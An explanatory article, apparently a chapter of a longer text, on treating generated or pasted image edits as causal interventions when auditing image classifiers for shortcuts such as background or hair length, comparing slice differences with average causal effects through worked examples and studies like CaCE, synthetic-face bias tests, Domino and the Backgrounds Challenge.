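# Generated image edits as causal interventions on image classifiers

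## Background: classifiers, attributes and interventions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "cow" or "dog". Auditors often want to know whether a score depends on something that should not matter, such as the field behind the cow or the length of a person's hair. One way to find out is to change that feature, with editing software or a model that generates images, and run the classifier on both versions. If the score changes, whether an auditor can say the feature caused the change depends partly on what the edit did to the picture and partly on what "caused" means here. Defining "caused" requires some vocabulary from the statistics of cause and effect.

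### A cow on the beach

A training algorithm adjusts a cow classifier's parameters on labelled photographs until the classifier's outputs mostly match the labels. The parameters do not change after training, so the classifier is a fixed function f. For an image x, the classifier score f(x) is the number, usually a probability between 0 and 1, that f assigns to "cow". An attribute is a property of the image that one can name, such as grass in the background. The variable A represents the grass attribute, with A=1 for a picture with grass and A=0 for a picture with, say, sand instead.

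The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the labels that Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" at 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or higher. For a third cow, also by the sea, the closest label was "mammal". The photographs show different animals and will differ in pose, distance and light as well as in background, so this anecdote cannot show that grass made the difference.

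The main experiment by Beery and colleagues used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at twenty sites in the American Southwest. The same species live at all the sites, and the background hardly changes between images from the same camera. A classifier trained on images from ten of the sites mislabelled 19% of new images from those sites and 41% of images from nine sites that were not in its training data. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the relative gap between old and new sites grew. Scenery far from the animal is therefore probably not the whole explanation. New sites also differ in lighting, viewing angle and sometimes camera model, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

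The weakness of those 2018 models has persisted, at least in camera-trap recognition. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for 31 classes in British camera-trap images, reports that the literature has consistently described the problem for nearly a decade. Such models tend to learn features of the cameras as much as those of the animals, and their accuracy routinely drops when they are first used at a new location.

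A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. For example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a function that detects grass will do well on them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy problem to explain why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. A test set drawn at random from the same pool of pictures has the same regularities, so all three rules pass it. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to guessing, which showed that it had learned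 to go by position.

The remedy in that experiment was to break the link between position and label by hand. Breaking the link between grass and cows requires either collecting or making pictures of cows in places without grass.

### Attributes, pixels, score

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of random noise. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* lists four ingredients: external variables that the model does not explain, internal variables that it does, one function for each internal variable, and a probability distribution over the external ones. For a classifier, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used a model of this kind with two equations for the picture, to which the classifier adds one more. With B standing for every attribute other than grass (whether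 there is a cow, the breed, the weather, the camera angle), the whole chain is:

- (A, B) = h(u)
- x = g(A, B, e)
- score = f(x)

Here u and e are independent noise. The function h represents whatever makes grass and cows occur together in the world and in the scenes people photograph. The function g represents how the scene, the lens and the camera's processing turn the attributes into pixels. Nobody can write down h or g for natural photographs, but f, in the last line, is a computer program. Goyal and colleagues stress that the attributes can affect the score only through the image, so an auditor who has the image can compute f without knowing anything else about the scene.

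An intervention, written do(A=a), replaces the value that the first equation produced for A with a, and leaves B and the noise unchanged. This differs from observing A=a, which means selecting the pictures that already have that value. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) illustrates the difference with an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this formalism. A neighbour runs a sprinkler only in the dry season, so when you notice that it is off, you learn something about the season, and the ground may well be wet with rain. You learn nothing about the season if you turn the sprinkler off yourself.

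The two can come apart completely. The smallest example is from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their function has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first while ignoring the second. In the data the two inputs always agree, and both values are equally common. Read the first input as "there is a cow" and the second as "there is grass", and this is a perfect cow detector in a world where every cow stands on grass and no grass is without its cow:

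| | Average score, grass | Average score, no grass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Setting A by intervention | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Among pictures that already have grass, the average score is 1 because they all contain cows. If we add grass to every picture without changing the animals, the average is one half, the share of pictures with a cow. It is still one half if we remove the grass from every picture. The difference in the bottom row is the average effect of grass on the score, which is zero here because the function never uses the grass input. The top row is misleading because grass and cows are linked, which is an instance of confounding.

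Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, but they insist that this applies only to the technical system, not to causes outside the computer. For example, if adding grass to an image makes a classifier answer "cow", that does not mean grass produces cows. A cow's presence is a reason to label an image "cow", and in many classification tasks the real object causes the features. Inside the classifier, the features cause the output, so an edit can support claims only about the classifier.

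The model also assumes that someone could set A and leave B unchanged. Goyal and colleagues point out that this fails when attributes exclude one another. An edit can easily replace the grass under a standing cow with sand, but if the cow is grazing, it is less clear what the same image on sand would look like.

### Two pictures, one of them missing

Statisticians have a second notation for the same idea. For medical treatments, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* defines Y(a) as the outcome a person would have if someone set their treatment to a, whether or not they actually received it. Each person has one of these potential outcomes for every possible treatment, but only the one for the treatment they received can be observed. This is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. In the textbook chapter *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce gets the standard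 treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but nobody will ever observe that. Because of this problem, medical trials compare average outcomes between groups.

For images, let X(1) and X(0) be the picture as it would have been with grass and with sand, respectively, with the same cow, light, camera and noise in both. In the equations above, X(a) is g(a, B, e). The classifier then has two potential outcomes, f(X(1)) and f(X(0)), and the individual effect of grass for this image is f(X(1)) − f(X(0)). If the score is 0.94 with grass and 0.41 with sand, the individual effect is 0.53.

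Joyce's problem partly disappears with a classifier, because the auditor can run it on both pictures. The first run does not affect the second, and the auditor can repeat the test on as many pairs of pictures as needed. This is harder with human judges. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) opens with a well-known hiring study in which university faculty assessed identical résumés for a laboratory job, some headed "John" and some "Jennifer", and favoured John. A professor who has just assessed John's résumé cannot assess Jennifer's as though it were new, so a study of that kind must compare different professors and report averages.

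A classifier also nearly always gives the same output for the same image. Goyal and colleagues make the stronger claim that an image's pixels fully determine the output, leaving no room for probability or confounding. But some models keep a random component active when they run, and a company may replace the model behind an online service without telling its users. Running the same image at the start and end of an audit catches the more obvious cases.

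The auditor has only one of the two pictures. If the photograph on file is X(1), no camera ever took X(0), so the fundamental problem of causal inference now concerns the input rather than the outcome. Pearl's framework computes such a missing case in three steps, which Shukla gives as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the unseen noise from the photograph, action sets A to its new value, and prediction runs the equations forward again. For the cow, this would mean recovering everything about the scene that the photograph leaves implicit, swapping the ground, and rendering the result through the same camera. Nobody has h or g, so auditors use image editors as a substitute. The original and its edited version form an edited pair. The outputs of f are exact for those two pictures, but whether the edited picture can be treated as X(0) is an empirical question about the editor.

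*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three levels of causal question to research on the internals of language models. The same levels apply to image classifiers. "Pictures with grass score higher" is a claim about association. "Putting grass into pictures raises the score on average" is a claim about intervention. "This photograph would have scored 0.41 on sand" is a counterfactual claim about a single case. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence for one level does not justify claims at the next, and that counterfactual claims are the hardest to verify. With image edits, the classifier's score on the edited picture can be measured directly, so the only doubt is whether the edit produced the right counterfactual picture.

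There is an older objection to treating attributes as causes. The statistician Paul Holland, as quoted in *4.32 Causes*, wrote that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". By that standard, being tall or being a woman is a doubtful cause, since no experimenter could assign it. Image editing avoids part of this objection, because a photograph can undergo the removal of its grass and a portrait can undergo a change of hair. The unit that undergoes the change is then the picture, not the person in it.

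### The nearest flip and the altered attribute

"Counterfactual" has another meaning in this literature, and the two are easy to confuse. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Their example is a loan: you earned £30,000 and the lender refused you; had you earned £45,000, it would have agreed. To find such a statement, a search procedure looks for an input x′ that makes

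λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

small. Here y′ is the answer the person wanted, d measures the distance between the old input and the new, and λ is a weight that the procedure raises until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The result is the smallest change that flips the decision, under the chosen measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues say outright that they use no causal model and that they in effect treat the variables as independent of one another. Their aim was to give people usable information, and for that purpose they thought a causal model unnecessary.

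In the causal sense, an auditor changes one named attribute and measures the effect on the score, which may be zero. Parafita and Vitrià (2019) distinguished this approach from one that starts from a different output and then looks at what changed. For the cow classifier, a search for the nearest image that flips the output might return a picture with a little less grass and a slightly different muzzle, or one with scattered pixel changes that no human would notice. The auditor could not learn from either result how much grass matters.

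A null result also means different things under the two senses of "counterfactual". In one example, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance examination and race. The nearest changes that gave Black students an average predicted score included a change of race, which showed that the prediction depended on race. The nearest changes for white students did not include race, but they warn against drawing conclusions from this because the search finds only some of the dependencies. Setting race directly and observing the score would have shown whether race mattered for each student. An auditor who wants to know whether grass matters needs the causal sense for the same reason, and "counterfactual" has that sense from here on.

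### Where the idea came from

The philosopher David Lewis gave counterfactual statements a formal logic in 1973, and the statistician Donald Rubin and then Pearl turned related ideas into methods for estimating effects. Most work applying these ideas to classifiers dates from 2017 to 2021, when several groups of researchers ran similar experiments for different reasons. Some, like Beery and colleagues with their camera traps, were stress-testing. Others came from fairness research. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision about a person is fair if it would stay the same had the person belonged to another group, and two years later Emily Denton and colleagues altered single attributes of generated faces and recorded how a classifier responded. The rest wanted to explain predictions. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) placed the prediction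 model inside a causal model of its data, and Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, looked for the image features that affect the output rather than those merely associated with it. Goyal and colleagues, also in this group, combined a structural causal model, a generative model to carry out the intervention, and an average over pairs of pictures. The generative models of the time were weak, and they warned that theirs might add cars when asked for bicycles.

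## Comparing groups of images and editing them

An auditor who has no image editor can still look into cows and grass. The simplest way is to sort existing cow photographs into those with grass and those without, run the classifier on both piles, and subtract one average score from the other. A group of existing images that share an attribute value is a slice, and the result of the subtraction is the slice difference:

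E[f(x) | A=1] − E[f(x) | A=0]

Here E stands for the average and the vertical bar for "among images with". The average effect has an intervention in the same place:

E[f(x) | do(A=1)] − E[f(x) | do(A=0)]

Computing the second quantity requires both versions of every photograph, and the auditor has only one. The two quantities are equal if the presence of grass is independent of every other feature that affects the score, as it would be if someone had chosen each cow's location at random. Photographers don't choose locations at random, so the photographs with grass will usually differ from the others in several other ways.

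### One classifier, two collections

Take a classifier whose score for "cow" follows a simple rule:

score = 0.5 + 0.1 × grass + 0.2 × side view

Grass and side view are variables that equal 1 if the picture has that feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose an auditor tests this classifier on two collections of photographs. In the first, 75% of the pictures with grass are side views, compared with 25% of the pictures without grass. In the second, these percentages are reversed.

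| | Average score, grass | Average score, no grass | Slice difference | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second collection | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.1 |

Adding grass to any picture in either collection raises its score by 0.1. In the first collection, the pictures with grass average 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75 and the others average 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55, so the slice difference is 0.2, twice the effect of grass. In the second collection the slice difference is zero, and an auditor who looked only at slices would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores grass.

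For this rule, the slice difference is 0.1 plus 0.2 times the gap between the two shares of side views. If side views were more than 50 percentage points rarer among the grass pictures, the slice difference would be negative, and grass would appear to lower the classifier's scores even though it always raises them.

The same split works for any classifier. With X(1) and X(0) as the versions of a picture with and without grass, the slice difference is the sum of two parts:

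- E[f(X(1)) | A=1] − E[f(X(0)) | A=1]
- E[f(X(0)) | A=1] − E[f(X(0)) | A=0]

The upper line is the effect of grass on the pictures that have it. The lower line is the difference between the scores the two groups would get if neither had any grass, so it contains only the effect of confounding. The upper and lower lines equal 0.1 and 0.1 in the first collection, and 0.1 and −0.1 in the second.

Statisticians usually deal with confounding by comparing cases that match on the confounder, which here is the camera angle. Among side views, the pictures with grass score 0.8 and the others 0.7; among the remaining views, the scores are 0.6 and 0.5. Both comparisons give the correct effect of 0.1. But this method requires a record of the camera angle and enough pictures for each combination of angle and ground. The same goes for breed, weather, distance and everything else that might matter. Goyal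 and colleagues think that nobody can list all such factors for natural images. The auditor cannot hold the pixels fixed instead, because grass affects the score by changing the pixels.

Both images in an edited pair come from the same photograph, so the angle, breed and weather match even if no one recorded them, provided the edit didn't change them.

### Experiments with a known answer

Goyal and colleagues call the average effect the causal concept effect. Their definition makes explicit that the effect depends on both the classifier and the process that turns attributes into pictures. For example, a classifier could respond differently to a stock image of a car pasted onto a street scene than to a photograph of a street with a car in it.

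To see how far slice differences stray from the effect, they needed data in which they could set the attribute themselves. They built three such data sets:

- **Bars.** Each image shows one bar, and the classifier has to tell horizontal from vertical. The attribute is the bar's colour, red or green.
- **Scenes.** The classifier has to tell bathrooms from showers. The attribute is an object, cut out of another photograph, that the experimenters pasted at a fixed size and place onto some of the scenes.
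- **Digits.** The classifier has to read handwritten digits, and the attribute is the digit's colour.

In each case they chose how often the attribute appeared with each class, trained a classifier on those images, and then flipped only the attribute in every test image. The average change in score is the true effect for that classifier. They compared this effect with the slice difference and with two estimates from a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short code and rebuild them from it, with the class and the attribute as extra inputs. For one estimate, the network generated both images of each pair from scratch. For the other, it rebuilt an existing test image with the attribute flipped.

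| Data set | Attribute share in the two classes | True effect | Slice difference | Both images generated | Test image and rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
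| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The first row is the clearest case. The classifier ignored colour entirely, yet the slice difference was 0.21. This follows almost directly from the composition of the data. If the two classes are equally large, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A perfect classifier therefore gives "horizontal" an average score of 0.6 on red bars and 0.4 on green bars, a slice difference of 0.2, whether or not it uses colour.

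When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the classifier did use colour, with a true effect of 0.58, but the slice difference was 1.00. On the digits, the true effect ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, out of a possible 0.2 or so, and the slice difference from 0.118 to 0.154. The slice difference was too large in every setting Goyal and colleagues tried. They had built the data so that the attribute always favoured the class it might help to predict, which pushes the error upward. A slice difference can also be too small, as in the second cow collection.

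Of the two estimates from the generator, the one that generated both images came close to the truth throughout. The one that started from existing test images, as an auditor with a folder of photographs would, found only about half of the effect in the most biased bars and scenes, and almost none in the bars with a 99/50 split. In that procedure only one image of each pair passes through the generator, so the two images may differ in more than the attribute, and the flip may also be incomplete. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

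The fourth data set, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as eyeglasses and blonde hair. The classifier had to tell men from women. Nobody could photograph the same celebrities again with different hair, so Goyal and colleagues used a second image generator, StarGAN, as a substitute for the true value. With blonde hair on 99% of the women and 1% of the men, StarGAN's edits gave an effect of 0.52, the autoencoder's two estimates were 0.59 and 0.51, and the slice difference was 0.75. This is weaker evidence than the bars provide, because the two generators could agree and both be wrong, for example if both also softened the face when they lightened the hair. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator for cases without a known answer, but warn that passing them does not prove an estimate correct.

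On the digits, a large network was more sensitive to the colour bias than a simple one trained on the same data. The average effect therefore depends on the trained classifier, and an auditor cannot determine it from the training data alone.

### Hair length or skin tone

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial systems that label a face as male or female. They compared slices of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of six parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa, and found far higher error rates for dark-skinned women than for any other group. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) asked whether skin tone caused such errors. They trained two gender classifiers on public collections of faces, and both did worst on dark-skinned women in their copy of the benchmark,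 as the commercial systems had.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then needed faces that differed only in skin tone. They used StyleGAN2, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic portrait of a person who does not exist. Paid annotators rated 5,000 of its faces for age, skin tone, hair length and other attributes, and the researchers used these ratings to find the direction in which to move the numbers to change each attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine. To correct this, they adjusted each direction so that moving along it would leave the predicted values of all the other attributes unchanged.

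With these directions they produced 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. The generator did not always produce the requested features, so annotators rated the new faces too, and the analysis used those ratings instead of the generator's settings. In all, the study used about half a million ratings. After removing faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and all children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 images.

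Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, as they did on the benchmark. Among women, short hair raised the error rate. Skin tone made no consistent difference once hair length and gender were the same. In a regression on all the rated attributes, errors were associated with facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age, while skin tone played a negligible role.

The two methods named different attributes because almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark's parliaments have short hair. A classifier that has trouble with short-haired women will therefore, on those portraits, have trouble mainly with dark-skinned women. Skin tone here corresponds to grass in the cow example, and hair length corresponds to the side view. The choice of method also changes the remedy. Based on the slices, one would add more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas based on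 the synthetic faces, one would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin tones, and more children.

The finding about skin tone depends on the quality of the edits, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found faults in them. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may be why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. Editing images of dark-skinned men to show women tended to add earrings, which the regression could not correct for because the annotators had not rated them. If a classifier uses earrings as a sign of a woman, the dark-skinned women in the synthetic set would be easier to classify than real ones, which could hide the disadvantage the study was meant to detect. The result on hair length among women does not have this problem, so it seems more reliable than the finding about skin tone.

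StyleGAN2 was also trained on mostly light-skinned faces, and the researchers could only partly compensate for that. They chose not to test commercial systems on the synthetic faces, because companies can change those systems without notice, so their result covers only two research classifiers. It offers a plausible explanation for the commercial systems' failures in 2018 but does not show that hair length caused them. It also does not change the finding that those systems failed more often on the dark-skinned women in the benchmark.

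### Failures that nobody thought to test

An auditor who edits images must first name the attribute to change, whereas slices can reveal attributes that nobody had in mind. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and some classifiers learned to look for the drain. These classifiers tend to miss patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital records may not show which images contain a drain, so an auditor who compares only the labelled groups would not see the problem.

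Slice discovery is the search for such groups without labels. Domino does it in three steps:

1. It converts every image into a list of numbers with a network such as CLIP, which has learned from captioned pictures to place an image close to the phrases that describe it.
2. It clusters the images by these numbers, by their true labels and by the classifier's predictions, so that the images in a cluster tend to have similar content and similar mistakes.
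3. It averages the numbers in each cluster, subtracts the average of the cluster's most common class, and looks up the phrase closest to what remains.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 cases in which they knew the failing group, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. It had more trouble with failures that come from a correlation between the label and something else, as with the drains. On natural images with this kind of failure, a crude baseline that sorted the images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's clustering.

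A cluster is useful only if a person can work out what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students slices from Domino and from a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, along with random samples of the classifier's mistakes for comparison. The students had to describe in words a group on which the classifier did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions this way. Among those, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically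 significant.

When at least 15 of the 20 images shown from a slice fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms search for mistakes, so they can pick the few failures out of a group on which the classifier does well overall. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices. Even a correct description shows only that accuracy is lower for broccoli on pizza, not that the pizza is responsible.

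More recent methods address some of these difficulties. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to systems that locate or outline objects in an image. It starts from hypotheses about where such systems fail, uses a vision-language model to find the matching image regions, and tests the hypotheses statistically. This last step is close to the check that Johnson and colleagues recommended. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) applies to classifiers that first predict a list of nameable properties and then compute the label from those predictions. It groups the misclassified images by which properties the classifier got wrong.

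Konforti and colleagues tested their method on Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water, making land birds on water a known problem group. On average, about 80% of the images most typical of a group their method discovered belonged to the matching problem group, against 62% to 72% for Domino on the same classifiers. The classifier labeled about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. One cluster of its errors consisted of land birds it had misclassified as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so the background was at most part of the reason for these errors. Konforti and colleagues could trace this because they can change a predicted property inside the classifier and recompute the label. This intervenes on the classifier's estimate of the bird's size rather than on the image, and it works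 only with classifiers built to allow it.

### Gaps without a cause

The largest recent application to medical images is *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). It follows *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), which found groups of chest X-rays with less than 60% accuracy that comparisons by sex, age or ethnicity had missed. Bissoto and colleagues used 223,228 chest X-rays and trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by the patients' records, and from 0.61 to 0.92 when a simplified version of Domino divided the test images into 15 groups.

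Some of that wider range comes from the method. In the worst group, the classifier caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but recognised only 2% of the normal ones, so it labelled nearly every image positive. The clustering uses the classifier's prediction as one of its inputs, so it can group images together because the classifier labels them positive. Any group formed that way will have similar detection rates, whatever the X-rays show. Bissoto and colleagues could not link the group to any factor in the records.

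Other groups are harder to dismiss. In one where heavy men were over-represented, the classifier caught about 10% of the enlarged hearts, plus or minus 10 percentage points. In the second-worst group, many images showed a pacemaker, which suggested that the classifier was relying on pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained it with extra weight on that group, and its balanced accuracy on the pacemaker images they could check rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This gain is small, and only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. The researchers state that their analysis finds associations and does not establish what causes the gaps. They also note that differences in chest X-ray results between men and women often come from tubes and other support devices that are more common in one sex.

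A gap in error rates can also appear when the classifier treats both groups alike. On their whole test set, Bissoto and colleagues found that a classifier caught 47% of enlarged hearts and recognised 94% of normal ones. In the groups they took from the records, the share of patients with the condition ranged from 10% to 24%. If the classifier's two rates were the same in every group, its accuracy would be 0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.89 in the group with the lowest share and 0.83 in the group with the highest. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually perform unequally, because the groups' data differ. The paper recommends evaluations that control for such differences, which again requires knowing and recording them.

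For some decisions, the uncorrected number is the right one. A hospital deciding whether to use the classifier on its patients needs to know how often it will be wrong about them, which can be measured directly on real X-rays of such patients. Similarly, if the first collection of cow pictures resembles those an app will receive, its users' grass pictures will score 0.2 higher on average, and the effect of 0.1 would be a poor forecast. An engineer who wants to know what will happen to the scores if the training data or the pictures change needs the effect, which the slice difference can overstate or understate.

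The methods can also be used in sequence. An auditor can examine a discovered group to find a candidate feature they may not have thought of, such as the pacemaker. Erasing the pacemaker from those X-rays and running the classifier again would test whether it affects the score.

### From an edit to a causal claim

Take again the cow that scores 0.94 on grass and 0.41 on sand, and suppose that an editor put the sand there. To conclude that the classifier relies on grass when it labels cows, the auditor needs four premises:

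1. The score changed only because the pixels changed.
2. The edit changed the attribute that the auditor names, here grass.
3. The edit changed nothing else that affects the score.
4. The edited images stand for the real images that the auditor cares about.

The first premise holds for a fixed classifier, since the image is its only input. By itself, it supports only the causal claim that this set of pixel changes lowered this score. The other three premises are needed to attribute the change to the grass, and to generalize from one edited photograph to the cow images the classifier will be used on. They concern the editor and the choice of images, so access to the classifier is not enough to establish them.

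If the second premise fails, the auditor is measuring the wrong thing. For example, an editor might turn the grass yellow but leave its texture unchanged. If the classifier responds to the texture, its output would not change, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it does not rely on grass.

If the third fails, the editor reintroduces confounding. Suppose the classifier follows the rule from the cow example, and the editor removes the grass from every picture but also redraws the cow in a quarter of them, so that it no longer appears from the side. The average drop in score would be 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the auditor would attribute all of it to the grass. The beards and earrings in the synthetic faces are side effects of this kind.

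The fourth premise can fail even when every edit is perfect, because an edit's average effect can depend on who is in the test set. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' own classifiers, short hair raised the error rate among women and made almost no difference among men, so the average effect of hair length depends on the share of women. An audit with few women would find a small effect, which would be correct for those images but too low for a service that mostly sees women. Balakrishnan and colleagues say an advantage of experiments is that the results hold for any population, because they describe the algorithm and not the people in the test set. This is true of the cow rule, in which grass adds 0.1 to every picture, but not of their classifiers.

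## How edits are made and what each method holds fixed

No editing method can change only the ground in the real scene where the cow was photographed, so each method holds fixed something it can control. This may be the cow's pixels, a set of numbers that a network inferred from the photograph, or the noise from which a network can redraw the photograph. The side effects to look for depend on what the method holds fixed.

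### Cutting out the object

The simplest method needs only an outline of the cow. A mask m assigns 1 to each pixel of the cow and 0 to every other pixel. If x is the photograph and b is a picture of a beach, the edited image is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · b

The cow's pixels are the same in x and x′, and nothing outside the outline survives.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used this method to build the Backgrounds Challenge, a public test of how much classifiers rely on scenery. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and grouped some of its categories into nine classes, such as dog, insect and fish. From these pictures they made seven altered versions of the data set:

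| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with tiles of the background | Original |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original |
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From a picture of the next class in the list |

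The outlines came from GrabCut, an older algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues dropped the pictures on which it failed and removed the worst outlines in the test set by hand. To make backgrounds without the original object, they took the largest strip of scenery beside the object and tiled the whole picture with it. They avoided inpainting, in which a neural network fills the hole, because the network might have learned to complete a damaged flower by adding an insect.

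A ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but 13.9 of those points were already lost in Mixed-Same, where the new background suits the object. Some of that loss must come from rough outlines and leftover scenery. The other 6.0 points are the background gap, the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. This gap ranged from about 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet and from about 13 to 22 for five trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained the difference between the two groups, but neither accounted for much of it.

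The gap is an average over randomly chosen backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, they found one that made the network predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. That figure shows how easily someone could mislead the network, but an auditor who wants the background's average effect should use the gap.

The two mixed sets can also supply edited pairs. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how classifiers use visual cues, matches each Mixed-Same picture with the Mixed-Rand picture that has the same cut-out in the same place. Only the background differs within each pair.

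Recent networks still show the gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three image networks that differ only in how they learned from captioned pictures. Each has a simple classifier on top, trained on the original pictures:

| Training method | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 points |
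| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 points |

The paper measures each drop from the original pictures. By that measure the new method, LeVLJEPA, does best, losing 17.2 points on Mixed-Rand against 18.1 for SigLIP. But cutting and pasting causes part of that drop. The background gap excludes most of this effect, and on it SigLIP is level with LeVLJEPA or slightly ahead, so the evidence that the new method relies less on scenery is weak. All three gaps lie within the range that Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 for networks trained on ImageNet. The networks tested in the paper are mid-sized research models, and the largest models of 2026 may behave differently.

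### What the paste does to the score

Mixed-Same is a good control only if pasting does the same damage on both kinds of background, and it may not. A cow cut out of a pasture often has a thin green fringe, which blends into another pasture but stands out on a beach. The fringe could then lower the score more on sand than on grass, and the background gap would wrongly include that difference as an effect of the scenery.

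Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested something close to this. They placed ImageNet objects on 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 pictures, then used the weights of ten trained classifiers to rank the pairs by how unlike the object's class was to the class the background came from. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew for all 35 networks they tried, by 9 to 19 points between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs. On a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, they measured the jump in brightness and colour across each object's edge and added it to a regression of accuracy on mismatch. The typical slope barely changed, from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks.

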